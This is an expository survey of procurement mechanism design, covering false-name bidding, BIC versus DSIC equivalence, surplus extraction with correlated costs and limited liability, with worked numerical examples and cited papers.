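False identities are harmless when the buyer awards a single indivisible job, because an invented rival can only lower the winner's price, but they can become profitable when the buyer assembles a team. Suppose A pretends to be two firms, each offering half the job for 0.35, while B offers the whole job for 0.9. Each half's threshold is 0.9 − 0.35 = 0.55, so A collects 1.1 instead of the 0.9 it would collect as one firm. If both false firms bid zero, A would collect 1.8.

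In *False-name-proof Mechanisms for Hiring a Team*, Iwasaki, Kempe and colleagues (2011) remove the incentive to split by doubling a team's total bid for each member beyond the first. A's two halves then have to bid less than 0.45 in total to win, and they can collect at most 0.9, which A would have received under its own name. The remedy is expensive for the buyer because the doubling also applies to real teams. In the worst case the buyer's overpayment grows exponentially with the number of suppliers, and Iwasaki and colleagues prove that no mechanism immune to false names can avoid this. No such mechanism can always hire the cheapest team either.

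The buyer can cheat as well. If A reports 0.7 and B reports 0.9, the buyer can tell A that B reported 0.71 and pay A 0.71 instead of 0.9, and A cannot find out. Akbarpour and Li (2020), in *Credible Auctions*, study this problem for selling auctions, under the standard assumptions and with payments only by the winner. They prove that an optimal auction can have any two of the following properties, but not all three: bidders act only once, honesty is a dominant strategy, and the auctioneer cannot profit from undetected cheating. The sealed second-price auction has the first two, and an ascending auction has the last two.

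In the procurement version of the ascending auction, the price falls until only one supplier remains. A buyer who invents a rival to push the price below 0.9 risks losing supplier A too. The buyer also never learns that A would have gone down to 0.7. *Private From Whom?* (2025) shows that the ascending auction has this privacy advantage over the sealed second-price auction.

Keeping its cost private is worth money to a winning bidder. Rothkopf imagines a builder that wins a public contract with an honest bid of $100 million when the next bid is $150 million. If the agency publishes the bids, the builder's banks, unions and subcontractors will know that it has $50 million to spare. A builder that foresees this will pad its bid, so honest bidding is no longer a dominant strategy when the builder has other deals to negotiate.

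Honesty is also only weakly dominant. It is never worse than a lie, but a firm that is sure to lose has no reason to bid honestly. In another of Rothkopf's examples, adapted to procurement, one firm's cost is uniform on 0 to 1, the other's is uniform on 0 to 0.5, and the buyer has a ceiling of 1. If the first firm stays away whenever its cost exceeds 0.5, it loses nothing, but the buyer's average payment rises from 0.54 to 0.67.

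Finally, "ex post" refers to the costs as the suppliers understand them. If A reports 0.7 in good faith, receives 0.9 and then spends 0.95, it has lost money even though the mechanism is ex post IR. If A can learn its own cost more precisely, it may also have a reason to study its rivals again. Suppose A's cost is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9, and a survey would reveal which. If B reports 0.3, A loses the job whatever the survey shows, and if B reports 0.95, A wants the job in either case. The survey is useful only if B's report is between 0.5 and 0.9. It is worth 0.1 if B reports 0.7, for example, so A would like to know B's report before ordering the survey.

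*How Competition Shapes Information in Auctions* (2023) finds the same pattern in the equilibrium of the second-price auction, where buyers learn their exact value only if it is close to their toughest competitor's. *Informationally Simple Incentives* (Gleyze and Pernoud, 2023) shows more generally that, when learning one's own preferences is costly, only mechanisms that meet a separability condition remove the motive to learn about others. Under the second-price rule, a firm that already knows its costs therefore gains nothing from learning about its rivals, but a firm still deciding whether to find out its costs can still gain from doing so.

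## When the stronger guarantee costs nothing

Requiring DSIC and ex post IR need not cost the buyer anything. For a single job with independent private costs, the buyer's best BIC mechanism already meets both conditions.

### The buyer's best auction

Suppose the job in the running example is worth 1 to the buyer, who can also leave it undone. The buyer still pays, on average, the virtual cost c + F(c)/f(c) of the firm it hires. The second term reflects the profit the buyer must leave to lower-cost types. If the buyer raises its offer to a single supplier slightly above 0.4, a supplier with a cost just above 0.4 will now accept, but the buyer must also pay the higher price to a supplier that would have accepted 0.4. With uniform costs, an offer of p is accepted with probability p, so the expected payment is p². Raising the offer increases the expected payment by 2p per unit of added purchase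 probability, or 0.8 at a price of 0.4.

The buyer's expected surplus is the average of 1 minus the virtual cost of the firm it hires. The buyer therefore does best by hiring the firm with the lowest virtual cost if that cost is below 1, and hiring nobody otherwise. With uniform costs, the virtual cost is 2c, so the buyer hires the cheaper firm if its cost is below 1/2. A second-price auction with a reserve price of 1/2 achieves this, paying the winner the other firm's report or 1/2, whichever is lower. *Learning Algorithms for Intelligent Agents and Mechanisms* (2022) works out the corresponding case for a seller, where the virtual value of a bid b is 2b − 1 and the reserve is again 1/2.

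One time in four, both firms' costs exceed the reserve of 1/2, and the buyer goes without a job that it values more than either firm's cost. The rest of the time it pays less on average, and its expected surplus rises from 1/3 without a reserve to 5/12. The suppliers' combined expected profit falls from 1/3 to 1/6. The buyer has to be able to commit to the reserve, since after a failed auction it would like to reopen bidding at a higher price.

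*Learning in repeated auctions* (2020) gives the general result for a seller: if virtual values rise with values, Myerson's auction earns the most expected revenue among all BIC and interim IR auctions. The derivation does not require DSIC or ex post IR, but the auction satisfies both because the winner pays its threshold value.

Suppliers' costs may have different priors. If A's cost is uniform on 0 to 1 and B's is uniform on 0.5 to 1, A's virtual cost is 2c and B's is 2c − 0.5. When A's cost is 0.45 and B's is 0.6, the virtual costs are 0.9 and 0.7, so the buyer hires B, although A would do the work for less. The buyer pays B its threshold, 0.7. Handicapping A makes B a stronger rival than it would otherwise be. The mechanism is still DSIC, but the buyer needs to know both priors to set the handicap.

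The virtual cost also has to rise with cost, a condition that *An Optimal Multi-Unit Combinatorial Procurement Auction with Single Minded Bidders* (2009) calls regularity. This condition can fail when costs cluster. Suppose the density is 0.5 for costs below 0.5 and 1.5 for costs above. The virtual cost is then about 1 just below 0.5 and about 0.67 just above it, so a buyer who hired the firm with the lowest virtual cost would choose a firm just above 0.5 over one just below it, and the rule wouldn't even be BIC. Myerson's remedy, ironing, treats a range of costs as tied and chooses among the tied firms at random. A supplier's chance of winning then never rises with its cost, whatever the rival reports, so the buyer can still make truthful reporting a dominant strategy.

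A buyer that cares about quality may not want a plain second-price auction, because low-cost firms may do worse work. *Optimal Procurement Design* (2025) finds that a second-price auction with a reserve remains optimal if the buyer's virtual surplus (its value from a firm's work minus that firm's virtual cost) falls as cost rises. If the virtual surplus always rises with cost, the buyer should pick the winner at random. If it rises and then falls, the best mechanism is a second-price auction with both a floor price and a reserve. Under all of these rules, a supplier has no reason to study its rivals' bids.

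### Replacing any BIC mechanism

Myerson's result concerns the mechanism that maximizes the buyer's own surplus. A buyer with other aims, such as spreading work among firms, may use an award rule that no payments can make DSIC. Earlier work had kept the award rule fixed and asked whether different payments could make it DSIC, but Alejandro Manelli and Daniel Vincent allowed the award rule to change too. In 2010 they proved that, in auctions of a single item with independent private values, every BIC mechanism has a DSIC counterpart that gives each type of each bidder the same interim expected profit. Gershkov, Goeree and colleagues extended the result well beyond auctions in *On the Equivalence of Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Implementation* (2013).

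In this example, two suppliers each have a cost of 0.5 or 0.7 with equal probability, and the buyer always hires one of them. The table gives supplier 1's chance of winning under an award rule that is BIC but can't be DSIC, and under its replacement.

| Supplier 1's cost | Original, rival at 0.5 | Original, rival at 0.7 | Original, average | Replacement, rival at 0.5 | Replacement, rival at 0.7 | Replacement, average |
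|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Under the original rule, supplier 1's average chance of winning is 0.6 if its cost is low and 0.4 if its cost is high. The buyer can therefore make honesty optimal on average, for example by paying 0.38 for a report of 0.5 and 0.28 for a report of 0.7. A low-cost supplier then expects a profit of 0.08 whether or not it tells the truth, and a high-cost supplier expects zero profit if it is honest and a loss of 0.04 if it lies.

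Suppose supplier 1 learns that its rival's cost is 0.5. Reporting 0.7 instead of 0.5 raises its chance of winning from 0.2 to 0.6. Supplier 1 would report truthfully at both costs only if the higher report brought at least 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 more in payment when its cost is 0.7 and at most 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 more when its cost is 0.5, and no payment rule can meet both conditions.

The replacement adds 0.3 to supplier 1's chance when the two costs are equal and subtracts 0.3 when they differ. This leaves every average unchanged, including the rival's, and a lower cost now helps against either rival. The buyer can pay supplier 1 as follows:

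| Supplier 1's report | Payment, rival at 0.5 | Payment, rival at 0.7 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.28 |

Reporting its cost truthfully is now optimal for a firm whether its rival's cost is high or low. If the buyer wants no firm to lose money after the draw, it can pay only the winner, giving a high-cost firm 0.7 and a low-cost firm 0.62 or about 0.64, depending on the rival's cost.

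Any shift between 0.2 and 0.4 would have worked, but 0.3 gives the smallest sum of squared winning chances. Gershkov and colleagues' general method is to choose the award rule that minimizes this sum among all rules with the same averages.

To see why that rule must be DSIC, suppose that against some rival cost it gave a supplier a better chance of winning when its own cost was higher. A higher cost doesn't improve the supplier's chance on average, so it must reduce that chance against some other rival cost. The buyer could move the supplier's two chances slightly closer together against each of these rival costs, by amounts that cancel out on average. Nobody's averages would change, but the sum of squares would fall, because two numbers with a fixed total have a smaller sum of squares when they are closer together. That is impossible, since the rule already had the smallest sum. The argument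 covers finitely many equally likely types, and Gershkov and colleagues extend it to continuous distributions by approximating them with finer and finer grids. It builds on a 1991 theorem by Sam Gutmann and colleagues.

The theorem assumes that suppliers are risk-neutral, that each supplier's type is a single private number, that these numbers are independent, and that a supplier's payoff is linear in its own number and doesn't depend on anyone else's. Under these assumptions, every BIC mechanism has a DSIC counterpart with the same interim expected profit for each type, the same total expected surplus, and the same expected spending by the buyer. With a continuous range of costs, the counterpart is ex post IR whenever the original was interim IR, so the buyer gets both ex post guarantees. For example, the second-price auction is a counterpart of the flat fee.

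### What the replacement changes

In the small case, the expected cost of the work is 0.58 under both rules, but the buyer chooses between the suppliers differently. Under the original rule, the buyer always hires supplier 1 when supplier 1 has the lower cost, but hires supplier 2 40% of the time when supplier 2 has the lower cost. Under the replacement, the buyer hires the lower-cost supplier 70% of the time in both cases.

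These differences matter if the buyer chose its award rule for its outcomes in particular cases. Gershkov and colleagues give an example for a selling auction, which translates to a buyer who hires the cheaper of two firms but cancels the tender if their costs are more than 0.3 apart, perhaps because it suspects a mistake. With uniform costs, a supplier with cost c wins with an average probability of 1 − c or 0.3, whichever is smaller, so the rule is BIC. It isn't DSIC, because against a rival with a cost of 0.9, a firm with a cost of 0.7 wins and a firm with a cost of 0.5 doesn't. Under the DSIC counterpart, the buyer hires each firm with its average probability under the original rule, whatever the other firm reports. If the costs are 0.1 and 0.9, the buyer cancels under the original rule, but under the DSIC counterpart it hires the cheaper firm 30% of the time and the more expensive one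 10% of the time. That wouldn't suit a buyer worried about mistaken bids, even though everyone's average profit is the same.

The replacement also relies on lotteries. Yang and Yang (2025), in *Multidimensional Monotonicity and Economic Applications*, study problems with two players and two possible outcomes, such as which of two firms gets a job that the buyer always awards. They prove that a DSIC mechanism without lotteries can match the interim profits and expected surplus of another mechanism only if the two have the same outcome in every case. So if the original award rule can't be DSIC, its replacement has to use lotteries. A public agency may find it hard to justify awarding a contract by lottery, or to prove that the draw was fair.

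The equivalence doesn't preserve limits on total payments either. In the small case, the buyer spends 0.66 on average. With the original award rule, it could spend exactly 0.66 every time by paying each supplier 0.33 when their reports match, and paying 0.43 to the supplier with the lower report and 0.23 to the other when they differ. Suppliers would sometimes lose money, but the scheme is BIC and interim IR. The DSIC payments in the table total 0.62 when both costs are low and 0.70 when both are high, so a buyer with a ceiling of 0.66 couldn't always make them. Goeree and Kushnir (2011), in *On the Equivalence of Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Implementation*, suggest that the two kinds of mechanism are equivalent if any further constraints are ex ante or interim. A ceiling on each purchase is an ex post constraint, so the theorem is compatible with the gap that Belloni and colleagues found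 for mid-sized budgets.

Finally, the averages match only under the prior that the buyer used to construct the replacement. If that prior is wrong, suppliers will still be honest, but the buyer's bill may differ from the one it expected. (Bachrach, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Revenue Guarantee Equivalence between Dominant-Strategy and Bayesian Mechanisms*, prove a separate equivalence for a seller's worst-case revenue when the seller knows only an average.)

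### Suppliers who differ in more than one way

The equivalence can fail when any of its assumptions does. When costs are correlated, a BIC mechanism can be much better for the buyer than an ex post IC one. Interdependent values can also give BIC mechanisms an advantage. In one selling example from Gershkov and colleagues, each of two bidders has a signal of 1 or 10 and values the item at their own signal plus twice the other's. The best BIC mechanism gives an expected surplus of about 16.9, and the best ex post IC mechanism gives 16.5.

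*Wherefore BIC = DIC?* (Whitmeyer, 2026) identifies exactly which kinds of private information let a buyer have the stronger guarantee at no extra cost when values are private and types are independent. The answer depends on how types differ in their preferences between outcomes. Suppose a buyer has two lots to award, and a supplier's costs for them can be (1, 2), (2, 4) or (3, 6). Compared with the first type's costs, the second type's are higher by 1 for lot 1 and 2 for lot 2, and the third type's by 2 and 4. These differences are proportional, so a single number, such as the hourly wage, accounts for all of them. If the third type's costs were (3, 3) instead, its differences would be 2 and 1, and a single number could no longer account for all the differences.

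Whitmeyer arranges such differences in a matrix, with a row for each type and a column for each outcome, and calls the rank of the matrix the incentive rank. It is the smallest number of private indices needed to describe how types differ in their preferences between outcomes. In the example, it is one for the first set of costs and two for the second. If it is at most one, payoffs have the form

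u(t, x) = M(t)·f(x) + m(t) + g(x)

where t is the type and x the outcome for that supplier. A supplier can therefore have many secrets, such as its overheads, as long as they affect its profit equally under every outcome or work through the single index M(t).

Whitmeyer proves that an incentive rank of at most one is necessary and sufficient for every BIC mechanism to have a DSIC counterpart with the same interim profits and expected surplus, in every environment with finitely many types and outcomes and for every independent prior. The rank can't exceed one when there are only two types or only two outcomes. A tender for one indivisible job meets the condition because it has two outcomes for each supplier, doing the job or not doing it. With three or more types and three or more outcomes, almost all payoff functions violate the condition.

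The smallest failure has two players, three equally likely types and three alternatives. Player 1's payoffs are:

| Player 1's type | Alternative 0 | Alternative 1 | Alternative 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Player 2 has the same payoffs with the signs reversed. Whitmeyer constructs a BIC mechanism with an expected surplus of 2/3. Suppose player 1 has type 1. If player 2 has type 2, player 1 gets alternative 1 at a price of 2 by reporting honestly, a net loss of 1, but could get it for free by claiming to be type 0. If player 2 has type 0, player 1 gets alternative 2, worth 2, for free by reporting honestly and gets nothing by lying. Both reports yield 1/3 on average, so player 1 has no reason to lie unless it learns player 2's type. Whitmeyer adds up eight of the DSIC inequalities to show that any DSIC mechanism with the same interim profits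 has a surplus of at most 5/9.

A buyer whose suppliers fail Whitmeyer's test doesn't necessarily lose anything, since failure means only that equivalence breaks down for some mechanism in some environment. The loss depends on what the buyer wants to do. In *On Solutions for the Maximum Revenue Multi-item Auction*, Yao (2016) calculates it for a seller with two items and two bidders, and replacing each value v with a cost of 3 − v turns the example into procurement. A buyer values each of two lots at 3, and each of two suppliers has a cost of 1 or 2 for each lot, all independent and equally likely. The buyer's best expected surplus is 3 if it tenders the lots separately, 3.125 with the best DSIC and ex post IR mechanism, and 3.1875, or 2% more, with the best BIC mechanism. That BIC mechanism is also ex post IR, so the whole gap comes from requiring that honest reporting be optimal whatever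 the other supplier reports.

The gap arises when a lot is expensive for both suppliers. Suppose both have a cost of 2 for lot 1 and 1 for lot 2. Under the BIC mechanism, the buyer still buys lot 1, gaining 3 − 2 = 1, and pays each supplier 1.5 for half of each lot. A supplier with a cost of 1 for both lots could therefore gain 0.5 by claiming a cost of 2 for lot 1 when its rival has these costs. To prevent this in every case, the buyer would have to pay that supplier 0.5 above cost whenever its rival had exactly one expensive lot. But the lie is profitable only if it is about the rival's expensive lot. A supplier that doesn't know which lot is expensive for its rival expects to gain only half as much from lying, so a premium of 0.25 is enough under BIC.

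The rival of such a cheap supplier has one expensive lot with probability 1/4, and both suppliers have the same single expensive lot with probability 1/8. Under BIC, the buyer gains 1/8 from the extra purchases and pays 1/16 in premiums. Under DSIC, the premiums would be 1/8, which would cancel the gain. In this family of problems, BIC and DSIC earn the same exactly when separate tenders are optimal. Yao shows that this happens if the surplus on a cheap lot is at least three times the surplus on an expensive one. Yao had proved earlier that the best BIC revenue is never more than a constant multiple of the best DSIC revenue.

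Gershkov and colleagues had already given an example with two bidders and two units in which the best BIC mechanism earns 191/45 (about 4.24) and the best DSIC mechanism earns 38/9 (about 4.22). Tang and Wang (2018), in *Optimal Auctions for Negatively Correlated Items*, object that this example requires the seller to sell both units, and that a seller free to hold units back could earn more than either figure.

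In Tang and Wang's example, making honesty optimal in every case conflicts with ensuring that no firm ever loses money. They study a seller, but the example carries over to a buyer with a job at each end of a road of length 1. Each job is worth 1 to the buyer. Each of two firms has a depot on the road, with every position equally likely, and a firm's cost for a job is the distance from its depot to the job. The buyer's best expected surplus is 29/24, which it can reach with a mechanism that is BIC and ex post IR, or with one that is DSIC and interim IR. Tang and Wang prove that no mechanism that is both DSIC and ex post IR reaches it.

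In the best mechanism, a firm at the midpoint of the road makes no profit on average, so if it can never lose money, it must make exactly zero in every case. Suppose the rival's depot is right next to job 2. The rival is then as far from job 1 as possible, so the buyer gives job 1 to the other firm wherever that firm's depot is. Under DSIC, the buyer must pay that firm the same price for job 1 whatever position it reports, or it would claim the position that paid best. The price must be 1/2 for a firm at the midpoint to make zero, so a firm 0.8 away from job 1 loses 0.3.

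A single number, the depot's position, describes each firm, so the incentive rank is one and Whitmeyer's theorem provides a DSIC counterpart. But the theorem preserves only average profits. In a tender for one job, a high-cost firm is worse off than a low-cost one whenever it wins, so the buyer only has to make sure that the most expensive type doesn't lose money. Here, a firm far from one job is close to the other, so no single type is worst off in every case.

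## Correlated costs and the price of ruling out losses

The equivalence results assume that suppliers' costs are independent, but costs often move together because firms buy the same steel or compete for the same welders. A buyer can then check a supplier's report against rivals' reports, which the supplier doesn't control. Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean showed in papers from 1985 and 1988 that a seller facing correlated bidders can use this to take away their whole information rent. A buyer can do the same to suppliers, but only if they accept a loss in some cases.

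### A bet on a public signal

A job is worth €3 million to the buyer. The only supplier has a cost of €1 million or €2 million, with equal probability. After the supplier signs, a public signal, such as an index of local building costs, turns out to be high or low. The signal is high with probability 0.75 if the supplier's cost is €2 million and 0.25 if it is €1 million.

The buyer offers a single contract that pays 2.5 if the index is high and 0.5 if it is low. The supplier's profits are then:

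| Supplier's cost | Profit if the index is high | Profit if the index is low | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 (chance 0.25) | −0.5 (chance 0.75) | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 (chance 0.75) | −1.5 (chance 0.25) | 0 |

On average the buyer pays each type its cost, so it earns 3 − 1.5 = 1.50, as much as if it could see the cost. Economists call this full surplus extraction. If the buyer ignored the index, it could offer 2, which both types accept, or 1, which only the low-cost type accepts, and would earn 1.00 on average either way.

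If the supplier must never lose money, the buyer does best to wait for the index and then name a price. After a high index it offers 2 and earns 1. After a low index it offers 1, which the supplier accepts three times in four, and earns 1.5 on average. The overall average is 1.25. The buyer can't improve on this by requiring only that honesty be the supplier's best choice on average.

The buyer also gains nothing from relaxing the honesty condition when it uses the bet. The payment doesn't depend on the supplier's report, so the supplier would have no reason to lie even if it knew the index in advance. The whole difference between 1.50 and 1.25 comes from participation. A supplier with a cost of 2 signs only because it doesn't yet know whether the index will be low, and the bet would no longer work if the supplier could refuse the job after learning the index.

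A less reliable index requires a larger bet, as the table shows. Reliability is the chance that the index is high when the cost is 2, or low when the cost is 1.

| Reliability of the index | Payment if high | Payment if low | Largest loss | Buyer earns with the bet | Buyer earns if no one may lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.50 | 1.25 |
| 0.55 | 6.5 | −3.5 | 5.5 | 1.50 | 1.05 |
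| 0.51 | 26.5 | −23.5 | 25.5 | 1.50 | 1.01 |

At a reliability of 0.50 the index is useless and the buyer earns 1.00. With the bet, the buyer's earnings therefore jump from 1.00 to 1.50 as soon as there is any correlation. If losses are ruled out, earnings rise gradually with the index's reliability, which is more plausible.

The bet is also sensitive to small errors in the assumed probability. If a supplier with a cost of 2 faces a high index with probability 0.70 instead of 0.75, it expects to receive only 1.9, so it stays away and the buyer's earnings fall from 1.50 to 1.00. If the true probability is 0.80, the supplier keeps 0.1 and the buyer still earns 1.45. Overestimating the probability by 0.05 therefore costs the buyer ten times as much as underestimating it by the same amount. With a reliability of 0.55, overestimating by one percentage point is enough to make the supplier expect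 the same loss of 0.1.

### Rivals' reports as the signal

A buyer with several suppliers doesn't need a public index, because each supplier's report is a signal about the others' costs. Lavi and Feldman, in *Optimal Auctions For Correlated Private Values*, work through a selling auction that translates to two suppliers, each with a cost of 0.5 or 1. The two costs are equally likely, and the suppliers have the same cost with probability 2/3.

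In a second-price auction, a firm with a cost of 0.5 earns 0.5 when its rival's cost is 1, so its average profit is 1/6. A firm with a cost of 1 earns nothing. The buyer adds an entry charge that depends only on the rival's report. A firm pays 1/3 if its rival reports 0.5 and receives 1/6 if its rival reports 1. For a low-cost firm, the charge averages (2/3)(1/3) − (1/3)(1/6) = 1/6, which cancels its average profit. For a high-cost firm, it averages (1/3)(1/3) − (2/3)(1/6) = 0.

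The buyer's average payment falls from 5/6 to 2/3, the average cost of the cheaper firm. The mechanism is still DSIC, because no firm can influence its own charge. But half the time a firm's rival reports 0.5, and the firm then loses 1/3 whether or not it gets the job.

The entry charges also make collusion more tempting. If both firms have a cost of 0.5, they lose a total of 2/3 when they report it truthfully but make a total of 5/6 when they both report 1.

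### How different the beliefs have to be

Crémer and McLean's 1985 condition uses a matrix with a row for each supplier type and a column for each signal, where each entry is the probability that the type assigns to the signal. If the rows are linearly independent, which requires at least as many signals as types, the buyer can extract the full surplus with an ex post IC mechanism.

Their weaker 1988 condition requires only convex independence, meaning that no type's row is a weighted average of the other rows. Four types can satisfy this with three signals, but they cannot satisfy the rank condition. The drawback is that truthful reporting may be optimal only on average.

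*Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction* (Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon, 2018) explains how the contracts work. Convex independence guarantees that, for each type, there is a side bet that is fair given that type's beliefs but loses money on average given any other type's beliefs. The buyer pays each type its cost plus the outcome of its bet, and sets the stakes high enough that no other type wants to imitate it.

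In the example, a bet that pays *x* after a high index and loses 3*x* after a low one is fair to a supplier with a cost of 2. A supplier with a cost of 1 would lose 2*x* on average. Without the bet, that supplier would gain 1 by claiming a cost of 2, so *x* = 0.5 is enough to deter the false claim. Adding the bet to a payment of 2 gives the earlier contract, which pays 2.5 after a high index and 0.5 after a low one. A supplier that reports a cost of 1 can receive 1.

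When there are at least as many signals as types, almost every set of beliefs is convexly independent. Lopomo and colleagues point out that this is a puzzle for the theory, because it suggests that private information is usually worth nothing to the people who have it. The theory also predicts elaborate gambles that buyers and sellers rarely use.

Both of Crémer and McLean's conditions look only at beliefs, but the relation between beliefs and costs matters too. Suppose the example has a third type of supplier, which expects a high index with probability 0.5. Its belief is the average of the other two, so both conditions fail. Whether the buyer can still extract everything depends on this supplier's cost:

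- If its cost is 1.5, the original contract pays it 1.5 on average, and the buyer extracts the full surplus.
- If its cost is 1.4, the buyer can offer a choice between 2.2 after a high index and 0.6 after a low one, or 2.6 and 0.2. Each type's better option pays exactly its cost on average.
- If its cost is 1.6, any contract that covers that cost pays the other two types 1.6 on average between them. Their costs average 1.5, so at least one of them makes a profit.

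*Maximizing Revenue with Limited Correlation* (Albert, Conitzer and Lopomo, 2016) proves the general result for a seller. In procurement terms, the buyer can extract the full surplus with an ex post IC mechanism exactly when cost is a linear function of beliefs, and with a BIC mechanism exactly when cost is a convex function of beliefs. A buyer that always buys under ex post IC must offer every type the same payments, and the expected value of a single contract is linear in the probabilities. Under BIC the buyer can offer a menu of contracts, and the maximum of several linear functions is convex.

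Their smallest example shows how much the buyer can gain by offering a menu. Translated to procurement, the job is worth 3 to the buyer and there are three types. Two of them, each with probability 0.4, have a cost of 2 and know in advance what the signal will be, high for one and low for the other. The third, with probability 0.2, has a cost of 1 and thinks both signals are equally likely. The buyer offers two contracts, one that pays 2 only after a high signal and one that pays 2 only after a low signal. Each high-cost type picks the contract that is certain to pay 2, and the low-cost type is paid 2 half the time. The buyer earns 1.2, which is the full surplus. Under ex post IC it can't offer this choice, so it pays 2 in every case and earns 1.

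This gap grows with the number of types, |Θ|. Suppose the gain from trade can be 2, 4, 8 and so on, and each doubling halves the probability, except that the last two types are equally likely. The best BIC mechanism then earns |Θ| + 1, while the best ex post IC mechanism earns less than 4. Ex post IC mechanisms therefore can't guarantee to come within a factor of (|Θ| + 1)/4 of the best BIC mechanism, which is a factor of five with 19 types.

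Albert and colleagues also ran simulations with 30 types and a correlation of 0.1 between type and signal, averaging over 100 random distributions for each number of signals. The best BIC mechanism earned practically the full surplus with 10 signals, while the best ex post IC mechanism fell well short until there were 30 signals. With 5 signals, the BIC mechanism earned more at every level of correlation.

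These results probably make the bets look better than they are. Each distribution came from 1,500 random draws, so with 30 types and 10 signals there were five draws per combination on average. Much of the difference between types' beliefs is therefore sampling noise, but the mechanism uses these differences as though the buyer and the supplier both knew them exactly.

If costs can take any value in a range, full extraction becomes slightly harder. Preston McAfee and Philip Reny showed in 1992 that, under a condition like convex independence, the buyer can push every type's profit below any positive limit with a finite menu of contracts. Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon (2019), in *Detectability, Duality, and Surplus Extraction*, give an example in which even an infinite menu can't reduce every type's profit to exactly zero, because for some types there is no bet that is fair to them and unfair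 to every other type. In practice, the difference would hardly matter to a buyer.

### What the buyer gives up by ruling out losses

In the first example, a no-loss rule cost the buyer a sixth of its earnings. Lavi and Feldman prove that the cost can be far larger. For any fraction, however small, some two-bidder distribution makes the best DSIC and ex post IR auction earn less than that fraction of what the best DSIC and interim IR auction earns.

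A buyer that accepts the no-loss rule can use a good general-purpose mechanism, the look-ahead auction, which Amir Ronen published in 2001. In procurement, the buyer collects all the reports, picks the firm with the lowest reported cost, and works out the best take-it-or-leave-it price for that firm, given the rivals' reports and the fact that its cost is the lowest. With a single supplier and the index in place of rivals, this is the mechanism that earned 1.25.

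The look-ahead auction earns at least half of what the best DSIC and ex post IR mechanism earns. The proof depends on the no-loss rule, which prevents the buyer from paying a firm less than its cost. When the best mechanism hires a firm other than the cheapest, the buyer gains at most the value of the job minus the second-lowest cost. The look-ahead auction can always gain that much by offering the cheapest firm the second-lowest cost, so it earns at least as much as the best mechanism earns from all the other firms. It also earns at least as much as the best mechanism earns from the cheapest firm, since it picks the best price for that firm. With entry charges, the buyer can pay a firm less than its cost, so the limit on the gain from the other firms no longer holds.

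In the example with two suppliers, if the job is worth 1.5, the look-ahead auction earns 2/3 and the auction with entry charges earns 5/6. More generally, Lavi and Feldman show that the look-ahead auction secures at least a tenth of the full surplus if the average gain from hiring the cheapest firm is at least 0.13% of the largest possible gain. If each firm's distribution is symmetric, it secures at least 37%. The look-ahead auction therefore does very badly only when nearly all the value comes from very rare bargains.

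Dobzinski and Shaulker (2022) explain in *Rigidity in Mechanism Design and its Applications* that a buyer that allows losses has no comparable general-purpose mechanism. If the rank condition holds, the buyer can hire the cheapest firm and set the entry charges. If it fails, then for some distributions, every DSIC mechanism without lotteries that earns a fixed share of the optimum has an award rule that only a long computer program can reproduce. Lavi and Feldman offer a rough substitute when there are few suppliers. The buyer either runs the best no-loss auction or always hires one particular firm at a price that depends only on its rivals' reports, whichever is better. With two suppliers, this secures at least a third of the optimum.

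### A signal that the buyer keeps secret

Correlation can make BIC more profitable than DSIC even if no supplier may ever lose money. Suppose a job is worth 4 to the buyer, and the only supplier has a cost of 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2. The buyer earns 1 on average whether it offers a price of 1, 2 or 3. Suppose also that, one time in a hundred, the buyer learns the supplier's true cost from a tip that the supplier doesn't see.

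Public tips would raise the buyer's earnings only to about 1.01. If the tips are secret, the buyer can ask the supplier to report its cost. When there is no tip, the buyer always hires a supplier that reports 1 or 2 and hires one that reports 3 half the time, paying the reported cost in each case. When there is a tip, the buyer hires the supplier at its reported cost if the report matches the tip, and otherwise neither hires nor pays it. The buyer also pays a reward of 99 for a matching report of 1 and 49.5 for a matching report of 2.

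A supplier with a cost of 1 could gain 0.99 on average by reporting 2 or 3, but it would forfeit its chance at the reward, which is also worth 0.99 on average, so it has no reason to lie. No honest supplier ever loses money, and the buyer earns about 1.17. The buyer gains because, under an ordinary DSIC mechanism, a supplier with a cost of 1 that reports 2 also collects the profit the buyer must leave to suppliers whose cost is 2, whereas here the lie forfeits that profit.

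This case follows a construction in *The Value of Information Concealment*, where Fu, Liaw and colleagues (2017) prove that the advantage of BIC over DSIC can be unlimited under ex post IR. That advantage depends mostly on large rewards, though, and few agencies could pay 99 on a job worth 4. Fu and colleagues show that with one bidder, the advantage is at most a factor of 3 if the seller never pays the bidder and the distributions are regular. With several bidders, the look-ahead auction comes within a factor of 5 of the best BIC mechanism. In procurement, the condition on payments means that the buyer never pays more than the job is worth and pays nothing to a firm it doesn't hire.

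Secrecy is even more powerful if the supplier can lose money. *Randomly Wrong Signals* (2025) studies sellers that use machine-learning predictions of what a buyer will pay. In one of its cases, a seller that keeps its prediction secret collects all but an arbitrarily small part of the surplus from a single buyer, as long as the constraints need to hold only on average over the predictions.

### Suppliers who can't cover the bet

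A supplier with little capital can't pay a large penalty, so the contract has to respect a limit on its losses. The required loss follows from a formula that Michael Riordan and David Sappington derived in 1988 for a firm whose cost is correlated with a public signal. Danau and Vinella (2016), in *On the optimal use of correlated information in contractual design under limited liability*, restate it. The firm must be able to bear a loss of

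ΔC · p / (p − p′)

where ΔC is how much more the job costs this type than the next cheaper one, p is this type's chance of the signal that brings the reward, and p′ is the cheaper type's chance of it. In the first example this is 1 × 0.75/0.5 = 1.5. The denominator is the difference between the two types' beliefs, which is why the stakes explode when the signal is weak.

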